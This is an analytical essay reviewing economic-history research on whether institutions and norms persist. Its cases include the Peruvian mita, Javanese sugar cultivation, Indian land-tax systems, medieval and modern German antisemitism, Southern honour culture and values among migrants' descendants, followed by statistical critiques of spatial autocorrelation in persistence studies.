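Dell found that the mita lowers household consumption in the affected districts by about 25 percent today and raises the share of children with stunted growth by about 6 percentage points. She traced the gap through records from the Spanish Empire and the Peruvian Republic. Mita districts had fewer large landowners and less education. Estate owners elsewhere wanted roads and had the influence to get them, and the mita districts still have worse road connections. Migration may also contribute to the gap, if people with better prospects left the mita districts.

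Dell and Benjamin Olken studied another forced-labour system and found the opposite long-term effect. In nineteenth-century Java, the Dutch forced villages to grow sugar cane for nearby factories. *The Development Effects of the Extractive Colonial Economy* (Dell and Olken, 2017) compares villages on either side of the borders of the factories' catchment areas. Villages inside had more schools, substantially higher education levels and more village-owned land, both historically and today. People near the old factory sites are also richer than people near plausible sites that the Dutch did not use (*Colonial policies can result in economic growth*, publisher's summary, 2019).

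Both systems forced peasants to work for a colonial power but left different legacies, so their use of forced labor was not enough to predict their long-term effects. A plausible reason for the difference is that sugar processing brought transport and industry to the villages, whereas the mines took men away from theirs.

Neither study measures the overall effect of colonial rule. The villages outside a Javanese catchment area were also under Dutch rule, so the comparison misses any harm that fell equally on both sides. Some of the gain near the factories may also be activity that would otherwise have taken place elsewhere on the island.

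### A gap that opened after abolition

Land tax was the government's main source of revenue in British India. In some districts a landlord owed the tax for a village or group of villages, set the peasants' terms and kept whatever remained after paying it. In others the government collected the tax directly from each cultivator, or from a village body that owned the land jointly. These taxes ended with British rule, and several Indian states formally abolished the landlord class in the early 1950s.

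Banerjee and Iyer (2005), in *History, Institutions, and Economic Performance*, compared 166 districts, using data mostly from 1956 to 1987 and allowing for differences in soil, rainfall and altitude. Districts without landlords had yields about 16 percent higher overall and 23 percent higher for wheat, and their infant mortality in 1991 was 40 percent lower. In a comparison limited to 35 districts that bordered a district of the other type, the gap in overall yields was 15 percent.

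Banerjee and Iyer also used the date of conquest as an instrument. Officials rarely appointed landlords in areas that came under British control between 1820 and 1856, because opinion had turned against landlords by then. This method gives much larger estimates, with wheat yields about twice as high in districts without landlords. Banerjee and Iyer prefer the smaller estimates because errors in classifying districts could inflate the larger ones.

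The gap seems to have opened late. In the few yield records from the colonial period, landlord districts were ahead. They were about 7 percent behind from 1956 to 1965, which could be due to chance, and about 20 percent behind after 1965. Under constant retention, the gap would have shrunk steadily instead of growing. A study that ended in 1960 might have found no lasting effect.

Banerjee and Iyer attribute the divergence to politics. In the mid-1960s, Indian governments began to promote high-yielding seeds, fertiliser and irrigation. States dominated by landlord districts spent 29 rupees per person on development in this period, compared with 49 in other states, but passed almost twice as many land reforms. The researchers suggest that memories of the landlords set poor villagers against the local elite, so the two groups fought over land instead of jointly demanding schools and roads.

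State spending is only part of the explanation. Controlling for it removes much of the gap in the adoption of new seeds, but the gap in overall yields does not shrink. Broadstreet's blog post *Colonial Institutions and Long-run Development in India* notes that studies of this kind show that institutions that no longer exist still matter, but don't show how.

The timing is also in dispute. *British Colonial Institutions and Economic Development in India* (Kapur and Kim, 2006) found that districts without landlords were already ahead before 1965. The result also depends on how researchers classify some districts, particularly in the Central Provinces. Neighbouring districts also tend to resemble each other, which can make a gap look more certain than it is.

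### What the founders wanted

| Institution | Time from its end to the measurement | What survives | What its founders wanted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Settler colonies' legal institutions | Still in place | The institution, much changed | Rights and property for settlers |
| Extractive colonial states | Decades to almost two centuries after independence | Parts of the institution, and its effect | Revenue and raw materials |
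| African slave trades | A century or more | Only the effect | Profit from selling people |
| Mita in Peru | Almost two centuries | Only the effect | Labour for the mines |
| Landlord tax system in India | Up to about 40 years | Only the effect | A steady revenue and political stability |
| Forced sugar growing in Java | More than a century | Only the effect | Profit for the Dutch |

In the last four cases, the founders stopped getting what they wanted when the institution ended. Spain no longer receives silver from forced labour at Potosí, and Britain no longer collects land tax in Bihar. The effects that economists can still measure, such as stunted children in Peru and schools in Java, are unintended by-products. These studies therefore suggest that early choices can matter for a century or two, but they provide little evidence that founders can choose the lasting effects.

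Advocates need that second claim because the same institution can help in one place and do harm in another. The districts with fewer large landowners fell behind in Peru, whereas in India it was the districts with powerful landlords that fell behind. Suppose an institution will leave a legacy worth 100 units if its founder judged the direction of its effect correctly, and minus 100 if not. The expected gain is 10 units if the founder is right 55 percent of the time, but zero if the founder is right half the time, however long the legacy lasts.

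The shortage of intended legacies is partly a result of the method, though. A natural experiment works only if a place received an institution for reasons unrelated to how well the place would have done anyway. If a founder had put schools where they would help most, economists could not separate the effect of the schools from the advantages of the location, and would have to leave the case out. These studies therefore cannot show that deliberate founding fails, and they are poorly suited to finding evidence that it works.

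The settler colonies come closest to an intended legacy that lasted. Many early Australian settlers were former convicts, and they demanded jury trials, freedom from arbitrary arrest and elected representatives against the wishes of the British government. They won these rights, which Australians still have. But the settlers were copying existing English institutions, and they wanted the rights for themselves, not for the people whose land they had taken. Where such settlers lived also depended on luck. A British committee considered sending convicts to an island in the Gambia River but judged the likely death rate too high even for convicts, and the government chose Australia instead.

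A more deliberate case comes from Madras, where Sir Thomas Munro wanted the government to tax cultivators directly and the Board of Revenue wanted it to collect the tax through landlords. Banerjee and Iyer point out that each side predicted almost the same benefits from its system: it would raise productivity, protect peasants from arbitrary seizures, help them through bad years, secure the revenue and continue ancient custom. The Board won at first. Munro then travelled to London and persuaded the directors of the East India Company, who ordered the change to his system throughout the province after 1820.

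Munro's victory set a precedent well beyond Madras. Bombay's governor had supported him and adopted a similar system, and officials later taxed cultivators directly in Berar because neighbouring Bombay did. If Banerjee and Iyer are right, his prediction of higher yields came true, but only after about 150 years and with the help of crops and government programmes he could not have foreseen. The precedent held until the revolt of 1857. The British then wanted allies in the newly annexed province of Oudh, so they returned land to the great landlords there. In 1859 they declared the landlords' rights permanent, but those rights lasted less than a century.

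## Regional comparisons: norms of violence, honour and hostility

Colonial institutions left their clearest traces in incomes, roads and schools. People who want to protect animals or artificial minds must also consider attitudes, because such beings depend on how the powerful treat outsiders. Researchers have looked for lasting attitudes by checking whether the regions that were most hostile or violent centuries ago still rank highest today.

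### Attacks on Jews in German towns

When the Black Death reached Germany in 1348, many Christians accused Jews of poisoning the wells, and mobs and town authorities massacred Jewish communities. Voigtländer and Voth, in *Persecution Perpetuated* (2012), treat these massacres as a sign of medieval antisemitism and ask whether the towns where they happened were more hostile to Jews six centuries later. Their main sample is 325 towns with Jewish residents in both periods, and 235 of them (72 percent) had a massacre in 1348–50.

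| Measure | Towns with a massacre | Towns without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physical attacks on Jews in the 1920s | 8.2% of towns | 1.1% of towns |
| Nazi vote, May 1928 | 4.0% | 2.7% |
| Letters to the antisemitic paper *Der Stürmer*, per 10,000 people | 0.86 | 0.59 |
| Deportations per 100 Jewish residents | 35.6 | 24.2 |
| Synagogues damaged or destroyed, November 1938 | 93.8% of towns | 79.1% of towns |

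The result in the first row is the least secure, though it looks the most dramatic. Attacks took place in the 1920s in 19 of 232 towns with a medieval massacre and in 1 of 88 towns without. If one more of those 88 towns had had an attack, the ratio between the two rates would have fallen from about seven to under four. And 213 of the 232 towns with a massacre had no attack in the 1920s, so a town's medieval record was a poor guide to whether it would have one.

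The case is stronger when the measures are taken together. Voigtländer and Voth combined six of them into one index and controlled for each town's size and its shares of Protestants and Jews. Towns with a massacre scored 0.29 standard deviations higher than towns without one. If scores follow a bell curve, a random town with a massacre would be more hostile than a random town without one about 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

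The difference also shows up between neighbouring towns. Wertheim had a massacre and Königheim, about six miles away, did not. In 1928 the Nazis won 8.1 percent of the vote in Wertheim and 1.6 percent in Königheim. This pair is hand-picked, but comparing each town with others about 20 miles away gives much the same results as the full sample.

A 1924 election helps to rule out the possibility that towns with a massacre were simply more right-wing. Two nationalist parties with similar programmes competed in it, and one had split from the other to be more antisemitic. The less antisemitic party did 2.7 percentage points worse in towns with a massacre. The more antisemitic party did slightly better there, though the difference was not significant in the main estimate.

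The correlation between massacres in 1348–50 and attacks in the 1920s is 0.17. If the pattern faded at a constant rate over 19 generations of 30 years, each generation kept about 91 percent of it, which gives a half-life of a little over 200 years. The true half-life may be longer, because a single outburst is a crude measure of how hostile a town was. It may also be shorter, because nearby towns resemble each other for many reasons, and a lasting feature of the area could have produced hostility in both periods.

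The study is evidence that hostility to Jews lasted, but not that the massacres of 1349, or anyone's early choice, created it. The towns where mobs killed Jews that year had seen about one and a half times as many attacks before the plague as other towns.

### Where the old pattern broke

The medieval record predicts essentially nothing among the sample's 36 members of the Hanseatic League, a medieval alliance of trading cities in northern Europe. It also predicts less in southern cities that were open to trade and in cities that grew quickly after 1750. German cities before 1850 were too unhealthy to grow through births, so fast growth meant immigration. Geographical isolation made no clear difference, although one might expect remote towns to preserve old hatreds best.

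A weaker link between a city's past and its later antisemitism does not always mean less antisemitism. In the 1920s and 1930s, Hanseatic cities were less antisemitic on average than other towns. In the open cities of the south, events in 1349 were a weaker predictor of a city's antisemitism, but the average level was about the same as elsewhere.

The link between medieval massacres and the Nazi vote also weakened as the party grew, and had vanished by 1933. Voigtländer and Voth point out that the party had toned down its antisemitism to attract new voters, and that its support was rising everywhere. The old local differences could help to predict where people voted for the Nazis when they were a fringe party with 2.6 percent of the national vote, but not where the party would find the mass support that preceded its seizure of power.

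### An old voting pattern that came back

Local differences can also persist without showing in people's behaviour. *Persistence and Activation of Right-Wing Political Ideology* (Cantoni, Hagemeister and Westcott, 2019) examines votes for the Alternative for Germany (AfD), which began by opposing the euro bailouts and turned to nationalism and hostility to immigration in 2015. Across 10,963 municipalities, the Nazi vote in 1933 had no significant correlation with the AfD vote in 2013. The two were clearly correlated by 2017, when a Nazi vote one standard deviation higher was associated with an AfD vote 0.08 standard deviations higher.

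Cantoni and colleagues argue that the attitudes already existed and that the AfD made it respectable to vote for them. A researcher could explain away any null result this way, by calling the effect dormant. But Cantoni and colleagues also have survey data from 1996 to 2016, in which people in places that had supported the Nazis tended to give more right-wing answers throughout the period. Their views did not shift noticeably further right between 2014 and 2016. This supports the explanation, although many of the differences in individual attitudes were not statistically significant.

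Two different traits seem to have persisted in German towns, and the one that resurfaced in support for the AfD was not medieval antisemitism. Massacres of Jews in 1348–50 do not predict AfD votes. The AfD also did better where the less antisemitic of the two nationalist parties of 1924 had been strong, whereas that party had tended to be weaker where medieval massacres had occurred. A researcher who measured only "right-wing extremism" would have treated the two traits as one.

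The Nazi vote accounts for only about 1.5 percent of the variation in AfD support, roughly as much as unemployment or exposure to foreign trade. Allowing for religion reduces the estimated effect from about 0.08 to between 0.04 and 0.06, since Catholic areas were less likely to support either party. The link across 84 years is also weaker than the one Voigtländer and Voth found across almost 600. The two estimates are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that how much of a pattern survives does not depend mainly on how much time has passed.

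Population changes between the Nazi and AfD votes seem to matter more. After the Second World War, over 12 million ethnic Germans arrived from lands that Germany had lost and from elsewhere in eastern Europe. In some communities they made up half the population. Cantoni and colleagues found that where these expellees were numerous, the link between the two votes almost disappeared. The Economist's *Nationalism's deep roots* reports that in municipalities with few expellees and average far-right support, a 1 percent higher Nazi vote in 1933 was associated with an extra AfD gain of 0.3 to 0.5 percent between 2013 and 2017.

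### Honour and homicide

The best-known American case concerns violence between white men. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen argued that herders from the fringes of Britain brought a culture of honour to the American South in the eighteenth century. In The University Record's *English cavaliers responsible for Southern predisposition to violence*, Nisbett explains that herders cultivate a tough image and make a public show of answering insults because a thief can take their whole livelihood overnight.

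One pattern in their homicide data fits this account. In rural areas and small towns, white men in the South killed more often than white men in the North, but the excess was in killings that grew out of arguments, with no similar excess in killings during robberies and other crimes. If southerners were simply poorer or more criminal, both kinds of killing should have been more common.

Nisbett, Cohen and their colleagues also ran experiments with male students at the University of Michigan. An accomplice bumped into some of the students in a corridor and insulted them. Among those insulted, southerners had a larger rise in stress hormones than northerners. In another version, each student then met a large man walking towards him down a narrow corridor. Southerners stepped aside when the man was about nine feet away if they had not been insulted, and about three feet away if they had. The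 insult made little difference to northerners. These southerners had left the South for a northern university, so they may not have been typical. But they lived under the same courts and police as the northerners, so their present surroundings are unlikely to explain the difference.

To test whether the settlers brought this culture or the South produced it, Grosjean (2014), in *A History of Violence*, compared places with many Scots-Irish settlers to places with few. Places that had more of these settlers have more homicide today, particularly by white offenders, but only in the South and, more generally, where institutions were historically weak. Similar settlers in the North left no such legacy. In a 2011 draft, Grosjean also reported that the effect was stronger where herding was more common, and that other white settlers seem to have adopted the Scots-Irish culture.

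In a 2012 version of the paper, she explains violence in defence of honour as an adaptation to weak institutions. A reputation for revenge is useful when no sheriff will recover stolen cattle, but it becomes mostly a danger once the law can be relied on. The absence of an effect in the North suggests that the culture settlers brought with them mattered less than whether local conditions gave their descendants a reason to keep it. However, the South differed from the North in many other ways, above all in slavery, so weak courts may not fully explain the result.

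Cao and colleagues (2021) tested the herding hypothesis beyond the United States, using ethnographic records, folklore, data on armed conflict and a worldwide survey of preferences. Groups that had depended more on herding told more stories about violence and revenge, and they have more frequent and severe conflicts now. Their descendants also say they are more willing to take revenge. These findings make it less likely that the American result is peculiar to one region. But some of these groups still keep herds in places with weak states, so their conflicts may partly reflect how they live today.

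### Tolerance in Indian ports and resentment after slavery

Tolerance can last too. Saumitra Jha's 2013 study of South Asian towns found that medieval trading ports had about a fifth as many Hindu–Muslim riots as other towns between 1850 and 1950, even though their populations were more mixed. Muslims had dominated trade across the Indian Ocean, and Hindus in the ports could not easily replace them or seize their overseas contacts. Both groups therefore gained from peace and developed organisations and customs that supported it.

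The ports stayed more peaceful for two centuries after Europeans had broken the Muslim traders' dominance, so the original profits cannot explain the later calm. Jha attributes it to the local organisations that trade had left behind. The old ports were about a fifth as prone to riots as other towns in the earlier period, but this advantage shrank, and between 1950 and 1995 they were about half as prone.

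Slavery still influences political attitudes in the American South. Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2016) found that white southerners today are more likely to be Republicans, to oppose affirmative action and to express resentment towards Black Americans if they live in counties where enslaved people made up a larger share of the population in 1860. The researchers think events after emancipation helped these attitudes last. White landowners and politicians had reason to encourage racist norms because they wanted cheap labour and control of the vote, and families then passed those norms on.

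If that is right, much of the effect comes from choices people made after the institution ended, and different choices in the 1870s could have weakened it. The finding warrants caution, however, because the plantation counties lie close together and so provide less independent evidence than the same number of scattered counties would. Many also still have large Black populations, and white residents may be reacting to present-day politics rather than repeating what their grandparents taught them. The researchers tested this explanation and rejected it, but the effect of where Black Americans live now is hard to separate from the effect of slavery, which largely determined where they live.

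### When the level changes everywhere

All these studies compare places with each other, so they measure whether differences between places last. As the German towns show, this can tell us very little about the level of violence.

| Event | Share of towns affected | More common in towns with a medieval massacre? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Massacres of 1348–50 | 72% | |
| Anti-Jewish riots of 1819 | about 5% | Yes |
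| Physical attacks in the 1920s | 6% | Yes |
| Attacks on synagogues in 1938 | 90% of towns with a synagogue | Yes |

These events differ in kind, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. The two groups of towns kept the same order throughout, but the share of towns affected fell from nearly three-quarters to about one in twenty and then rose to nine in ten. In 1938 a Jewish family would have been only slightly safer in a town with a peaceful medieval record, and the decision that mattered most to them came from the national government.

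The AfD's rise is a milder example. In 2017, support for far-right parties was about 0.35 percentage points higher where the Nazi vote had been one standard deviation above average. The AfD's national share rose from 4.7 percent in 2013 to 12.6 percent in 2017 and, according to Inside Story (2025), to 20.8 percent in February 2025. In the 2024 European election, the party was still stronger in regions where earlier radical-right parties had done well, but it made nearly all its gains elsewhere.

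Levels of violence can also fall a long way and stay low. The criminologist Manuel Eisner has collected estimates of European homicide rates since the Middle Ages. In the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries, England had more than 20 killings a year per 100,000 people and Italy more than 50. By the late twentieth century, England had about 1 and Italy fewer than 2. Italy still had the higher rate after some 600 years, but both rates had fallen more than twentyfold and the gap between them had shrunk from around 30 to less than 1.

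Even the ranking of regions by violence did not hold everywhere. The Low Countries began nearly as violent as Italy and ended close to England. The medieval figures come from incomplete records and small populations, and modern medicine saves many people who would once have died of their wounds, so violence probably fell less than deaths did. The decline is still much too large for these problems to explain. Much of it was in fights between men in public places, so the kind of violence that honour cultures encourage became much rarer across Europe.

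Duelling ended faster, as one would expect of a coordination convention. A gentleman who refused a challenge lost standing only while other gentlemen expected him to fight. British gentlemen still duelled in the 1830s, despite centuries of laws and sermons against it, but they had almost entirely stopped by the 1850s. The custom survived in France and Germany until about the First World War.

### What keeps a local norm going

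Researchers have proposed four main explanations for why these norms last: family teaching, weak courts, local organisations and economic interest. The cases above let us tell some of these explanations apart.

Present economic interest cannot explain the German pattern. Jews had largely disappeared from Germany by 1550 and did not return in larger numbers until the seventeenth century, so for generations most towns had no Jewish residents to compete with or profit from. Economic interest may still determine whether an attitude survives, since the medieval pattern faded in trading cities, where hostility to outsiders was bad for business. The Indian ports suggest that such an interest can also matter early, by giving people a reason to set up organisations that later keep the peace without it.

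If Grosjean is right, the survival of a culture of honour probably depends on whether courts are weak. But the southern students in Michigan must have learned their reactions before they arrived, so weak courts cannot be the immediate cause of what they did there. The explanations based on courts and upbringing are compatible, because parents may go on teaching their sons to answer insults for as long as the law gives them little protection, and for a generation or two afterwards.

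It is harder to tell whether hostility passed down through families or through local customs. Voigtländer and Voth found no sign that formal institutions preserved antisemitism in German towns, but churches displayed carvings that mocked Jews, and the Bavarian town of Deggendorf celebrated its fourteenth-century massacre every year until 1968. A child could have learned hostility from a parent or from public displays like these. The effect of newcomers slightly favours the family explanation. If customs had been the main channel, the children of immigrants would have picked up the local attitude, and the old pattern should have survived large inflows better than it did. But a big enough inflow can change the customs as well.

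This difference matters to an advocate because a norm passed down in families will spread when people move and weaken when strangers arrive, while a norm maintained by local organisations may survive a change of population but not the closure of the organisations. Regional comparisons cannot show which kind is more common, because in most of these places the population stayed in the same surroundings. Voigtländer and Voth, for example, estimate that more than half of the people living in a typical German town in 1920 had ancestors who lived there in 1350.

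## Descendants of migrants: values separated from places

Families who migrate leave most of their old surroundings behind, so studying their descendants can show whether a value is passed down in families or depends on where people live. Researchers compare people who live under the same laws, often in the same city, but whose ancestors came from different countries. If the grandchildren of Italians and Swedes in Chicago still differ in the way Italy and Sweden do, American institutions can't be the reason.

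The main weakness of this design is that people who migrate are not a random sample of their country. Suppose that support for some tradition averages 40 points in the old country and 60 in the new one, but the people who leave average 50. If their children average 55, a researcher who uses the old country's average as the starting point will conclude that a quarter of the gap remains, or 5 points out of 20. But the families started only 10 points from the new country's average, so half of their gap remains. Selection can also exaggerate persistence, for instance if the people who leave are those most attached to a faith that their government persecutes.

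Migrants also bring money, schooling and contacts, and those who settle together often rebuild their churches and clubs. A lasting difference therefore does not prove that parents taught it to their children.

### Ploughs, slave raids and marriage rules

*On the Origins of Gender Roles* (Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn, 2013) tests the old idea that plough farming had a lasting effect on women's work. Ploughing takes more upper-body strength than hoeing and is harder to combine with looking after children, so in societies that used the plough, men did most of the field work and women worked at home. Women whose ancestors used the plough are less likely to have paid jobs today. The pattern also appears among the children of immigrants in Europe and the United States, so it does not depend on the laws or labour markets of the countries their parents left.

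Giuliano and Nunn (2021), in *Understanding Cultural Persistence and Change*, compared 165 countries by who did the farming before industrialisation. Their estimates, which adjust for income and continent, imply that women's workforce participation in 2012 was about 25 percentage points higher where women had done all the farm work than where men had done all of it.

Nunn and Wantchekon (2011), in *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa*, studied people who live outside their ethnic group's ancestral area. For each person, they measured how many people slave traders took from the person's ethnic group and how many they took from the area where the person lives now. Losses in the area should predict mistrust if the raids reduced trust by ruining local institutions, while losses in the ethnic group should predict it if the raids taught families to be wary. Both predicted mistrust,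 but most of the effect came from the ethnic group's losses. The result may depend on a few countries where trust is especially low.

*The Church, intensive kinship, and global psychological variation* (Schulz and colleagues, 2019) argues that the medieval Western Church broke up clans by banning marriage between cousins and other relatives, which made people rely more on strangers. Populations that spent longer under the Church are more individualistic today and more trusting of strangers, and the children of immigrants in Europe differ in a similar way depending on where their parents came from. Those populations also shared much else in European history, so the evidence for the correlation is stronger than the evidence that the Church's marriage ban caused it.

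As with the colonial legacies, nobody chose the values that lasted in these cases. The Church wanted fewer marriages between relatives, but it was not trying to produce individualists.

### Four generations in the United States

Measuring how fast values fade requires data on several generations of the same families. Giavazzi, Petkov and Schiantarelli (2019), in *Culture*, approximated this with answers to 24 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey, between 1978 and 2014. The respondents were of British, Irish, German, Italian, Polish, Scandinavian and Mexican descent.

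Simply comparing first-generation and fourth-generation respondents would be misleading, because the Irish who arrived in the 1890s brought different values from those who arrived after 1945. Giavazzi and colleagues therefore built a synthetic family line, in which respondents of the right age and generation stand in for real relatives. The line starts with immigrants born around 1900 and ends with fourth-generation Americans born after 1966. (There were so few of the earliest immigrants that the first generation also includes some born as late as 1941.)

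For each question, the researchers measured how far each group was from an American norm, allowing for income, education and other circumstances. They counted a group as converging if its distance from the norm had at least halved since the first generation. The table shows the share of cases that met this standard.

| Attitudes | By the second generation | By the fourth generation |
| --- | --- | --- |
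| Cooperation (whether others are trustworthy, fair and helpful) | 33% | 81% |
| Family and children | 43% | 67% |
| Women's roles | 43% | 64% |
| Religion | 46% | 60% |
| Abortion | 50% | 57% |
| Whether work or luck brings success | 57% | 57% |
| Sexual morality | 43% | 43% |
| Government and politics | 43% | 38% |

Attitudes to cooperation seem the most persistent after two generations, when most earlier studies stopped, but are the least persistent after four. By the fourth generation, all seven groups had closed at least half the gap on whether people are helpful and on whether divorce should be easier. Five had done so on trust, while people of Italian and Mexican descent were still well below the norm. Only two had done so on general political views or on whether the government should help the poor.

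Giavazzi and colleagues explain the difference by what a child gains from fitting in. People who share their neighbours' expectations about trust find it easier to trade and work with them. Holding a different view of abortion does a person little harm at work, and parents may mind more if their child abandons the family's position. If this is right, moral views about animals are probably among the values that change slowly, because holding an unusual one rarely prevents anyone from doing business.

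By the fourth generation, Germans had converged on 79 percent of the questions and Poles on 38 percent. Groups with stronger family ties and more segregated neighbourhoods tended to converge less. This fits the model in which parents and surroundings shape values, but seven groups are too few to establish it.

The table also covers few groups, so on a single question a difference of one group changes the result by 14 percentage points. Only cooperation and family attitudes show an increase between the second and fourth generations that is clearly larger than chance would produce.

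The method also makes convergence look stronger than it is. Some groups have very few first-generation respondents, so chance can inflate their distance from the norm, and an inflated gap tends to shrink in the next sample even if nobody's attitudes change. For example, the 22 first-generation Scandinavians who answered the question on trust were far more trusting than the norm, while the second generation was almost exactly at it. The norm is also the average of the fourth generation of the European groups, so the larger groups were bound to end up close to it. Both problems apply to every question, so they don't easily explain why some attitudes converged more than others.

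The ranking of attitudes by how quickly they converge is only partly the same in the two versions of *Culture*, by Giavazzi, Schiantarelli and Petkov. The earlier discussion paper listed attitudes to redistribution, effort and premarital sex among those that converge quickly, but the 2019 version lists them among the slower ones. Both versions found that attitudes to cooperation converge quickly and political orientation slowly, so these findings deserve the most confidence.

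### How fast inherited trust fades

Giavazzi and colleagues also measured how strongly the attitudes of migrants' descendants were linked to those of people of the same age in the country their ancestors had left. This differs from measuring their distance to the American norm. For trust, the link was 0.39 in the first generation, then 0.34, 0.26 and 0.22 in later generations.

The fourth-generation figure is 56 percent of the first, so each generation kept about 83 percent of the link on average (0.83³ is roughly 0.56). At that rate, half of it would be gone in a little under four generations, or about 90 years. Comparing the descendants with the cohort that the first migrants came from, instead of with people of their own age, gives nearly the same rate, 84 percent. German towns kept more of their old hostility to Jews, about 91 percent per generation. One would expect this difference if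 staying in the same surroundings helps to preserve an attitude, but the measures are too different for a close comparison.

If the 83 percent rate continued for 20 generations, or 500 years, about 2 percent of the original link would remain. This forecast is very unreliable, because if the first and last estimates were each wrong by one standard error in opposite directions, the true rate could be as low as 70 percent or as high as 96 percent. After 500 years, a 70 percent rate would leave less than a thousandth of the link, while a 96 percent rate would leave nearly half.

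There is also no good reason to assume that differences between countries fade at a constant rate. In Giuliano and Nunn's data, a gap of 10 percentage points between two countries in women's employment in 1970 predicts a gap of only 3.3 points in 2012. At that rate, the predicted gap would be less than 1 point after a century. Yet a 10-point gap in women's share of farming before industrialisation still predicts a 2.5-point gap in women's employment in 2012. The two measures are not on the same scale, but they suggest that part of a difference can fade within decades while the rest lasts much longer.

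The survey may also overstate how much trust families retained. About a fifth of respondents could not name a main country of origin. Those who still identify with one after four generations may come from the families that kept most of its culture.

The choice of measure matters for religion. The link between how often people pray and their country of origin fell from 0.39 in the first generation to 0.05 in the third, which is indistinguishable from zero. But even in the fourth generation, three of the seven groups had not halved their distance from the American norm on prayer. A group can apparently stay distinctive without staying close to its ancestors' beliefs. Someone who founds a community to preserve a particular value would count only staying close to that value as success.

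### Unstable climates and weaker traditions

Some migrants abandon their values almost at once. The Puritans who settled Providence Island, off the coast of Nicaragua, in the early seventeenth century turned to privateering and large-scale slavery. Giuliano and Nunn tested whether people value tradition less if their ancestors' environment kept changing, which could explain why only some traditions last.

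Their model is a version of Rogers's that calls the copiers traditionalists. Suppose a person gains 10 from the right action, loses 10 from the wrong one and loses 3 by working out which is right. If the environment is redrawn at random in one generation out of 20, the population settles at about 88 percent traditionalists. The share falls to 42 percent at one generation out of five, and traditionalists die out at three out of ten or more.

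To measure instability, the researchers used temperatures reconstructed from tree rings, ice cores, corals and other natural records. They divided the years from 500 to 1900 into seventy 20-year generations and calculated how much the average temperature varied from one generation to the next. They matched these figures to the places where each ethnic group had traditionally lived.

The main measure of attachment to tradition comes from the World Values Survey, which asks people how closely they resemble someone who follows the customs of their family or religion. Across 75 countries, one standard deviation more instability was associated with an average answer 0.20 points lower on a six-point scale, or about a third of a standard deviation. Among people living in the same country, the difference was only 0.08 points, so much of the larger figure may come from other differences between countries.

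The effect on the persistence of behaviour looks stronger. In the country with the most stable ancestral climate, a 10-point difference in women's employment in 1970 predicted a 6.6-point difference in 2012, while in the country with the least stable, it predicted essentially none. Polygamy and cousin marriage also persisted less where ancestral climates had varied more.

Comparing migrants' descendants helps rule out today's climate as the explanation. Nearly everyone in the countries of origin marries a compatriot, but only 32 percent of immigrants' married daughters in the United States had a husband of the same origin. Among women living in the same city, one standard deviation more instability in the ancestral climate lowered that share by 4.4 percentage points. The effect was weaker for sons. About 12 percent of American-born people with ancestors from non-English-speaking countries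 spoke a foreign language at home, and the same increase in instability lowered that share by 3.1 points.

Giuliano and Nunn tested for selective migration by checking whether countries with unstable climates send more emigrants, and found no relationship. But the people who leave could still be unusually attached to tradition, or unusually detached from it. Their study of Indigenous peoples in the United States and Canada avoids this problem because these peoples did not choose to emigrate. People whose ancestral lands had less stable climates were less likely to speak their traditional language. However, governments also displaced many of these peoples and pressed them to give up their languages, and that pressure may have varied between groups.

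The results for individuals are now in doubt. Bertoli, Clerc and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding cultural persistence and change*, compared the published descriptions of these analyses with the computer code and found several major inconsistencies. A correction by the journal fixed some, but the rest affect a substantial portion of the observations. When Bertoli and colleagues changed the code to match the text, the relationship between climate and tradition became "more nuanced". They did not check the comparisons between countries, but those results are the most open to other explanations. It is still plausible that instability weakens tradition, but the measured size of the effect is too uncertain to use in a forecast.

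## Statistical checks on the persistence studies

Most of the studies in the last three sections compare places, and neighbouring places tend to resemble each other. This resemblance, known as spatial autocorrelation, can make two unrelated things look closely connected. The economist Morgan Kelly (2019), in *The standard errors of persistence*, warned that many findings about history's lasting effects might be spurious for this reason.

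### How unrelated maps come to match

Kelly (2021), in *Persistence, Randomization, and Spatial Noise*, illustrates the problem by treating each town's income as its height above sea level. Rich towns usually border other rich towns, so the map has gently rolling hills. A map of something unrelated, such as medieval heresy trials, has hills of its own. When each map has only a few hills, those on one can easily line up by chance with the hills or hollows on the other. Each town on a hill then looks like separate evidence of a connection, although all of them reflect the same coincidence.

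Researchers usually judge a connection by its t statistic, the estimate divided by its standard error (the typical size of its chance error). In *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, Conley and Kelly (2024) tested how misleading this can be. They placed 250 simulated towns at random in a square and gave each town a "historical" value and a "modern" one. They generated the two sets of values separately at random, making neighbouring towns similar to a realistic degree in each set.

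| Size of t statistic | Expected if towns were independent | Share of simulations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Above 2 | about 5% | 38% |
| Above 3 | about 0.3% | 21% |
| Above 4 | less than 0.01% | 8% |

To keep false alarms down to 5 percent, a researcher would have to require a t statistic of at least 4.4. These 250 towns give about as much information for estimating an average as 12 independent ones. The simulation also leaves out broad trends, which would make the problem worse. Many things in Italy change from north to south, for example, so they correlate with each other whether or not they are connected.

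Large t statistics had seemed to be the best answer to sceptics, because a researcher might push a t statistic past 2 by trying different controls but would be unlikely to push it past 5. According to Kelly's slides for *Understanding persistence* (2020), 14 of 25 leading studies reported values above 3.3, and six reported values above 5.1.

### Thirty studies against artificial noise

Kelly (2019) replaced the main historical variable in 27 studies with artificial noise, and in most cases the noise fitted the modern data better. His *Understanding Persistence* (2020) applied three simple checks for spatial trends to 25 studies. The effects typically shrank by more than half, and most of the well-known results were no longer significant. Arroyo Abad and Maurer (2021) also reviewed the literature critically in *History Never Really Says Goodbye*.

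These papers did not settle how to calculate the right standard error. In 2021 Kelly showed that the existing corrections disagreed widely, giving t statistics from 0.9 to 2.5 for one study. He then wrote the 2024 paper with Timothy Conley, who had developed one of those corrections. The journal version appeared in the *Journal of International Economics* in 2025.

Conley and Kelly use two tests and a corrected regression. The placebo test keeps the modern outcome but replaces the historical variable with artificial ones that have the same spatial pattern and no connection to the outcome. If the real variable predicts the outcome little better than the artificial ones do, the study's evidence is weak. The test also shows whether a study's standard errors are too small, since only about 5 percent of the artificial variables should look significant at the 5 percent level. More than 10 percent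 looked significant in 21 of the 24 studies where Conley and Kelly could run this test, including 38 percent in the study that links kinship to individualism.

The synthetic outcome test instead keeps the historical variable and replaces the modern outcome with a spatial trend plus noise. In 14 of the 30 original regressions, the real result was not clearly stronger than the results with these invented outcomes.

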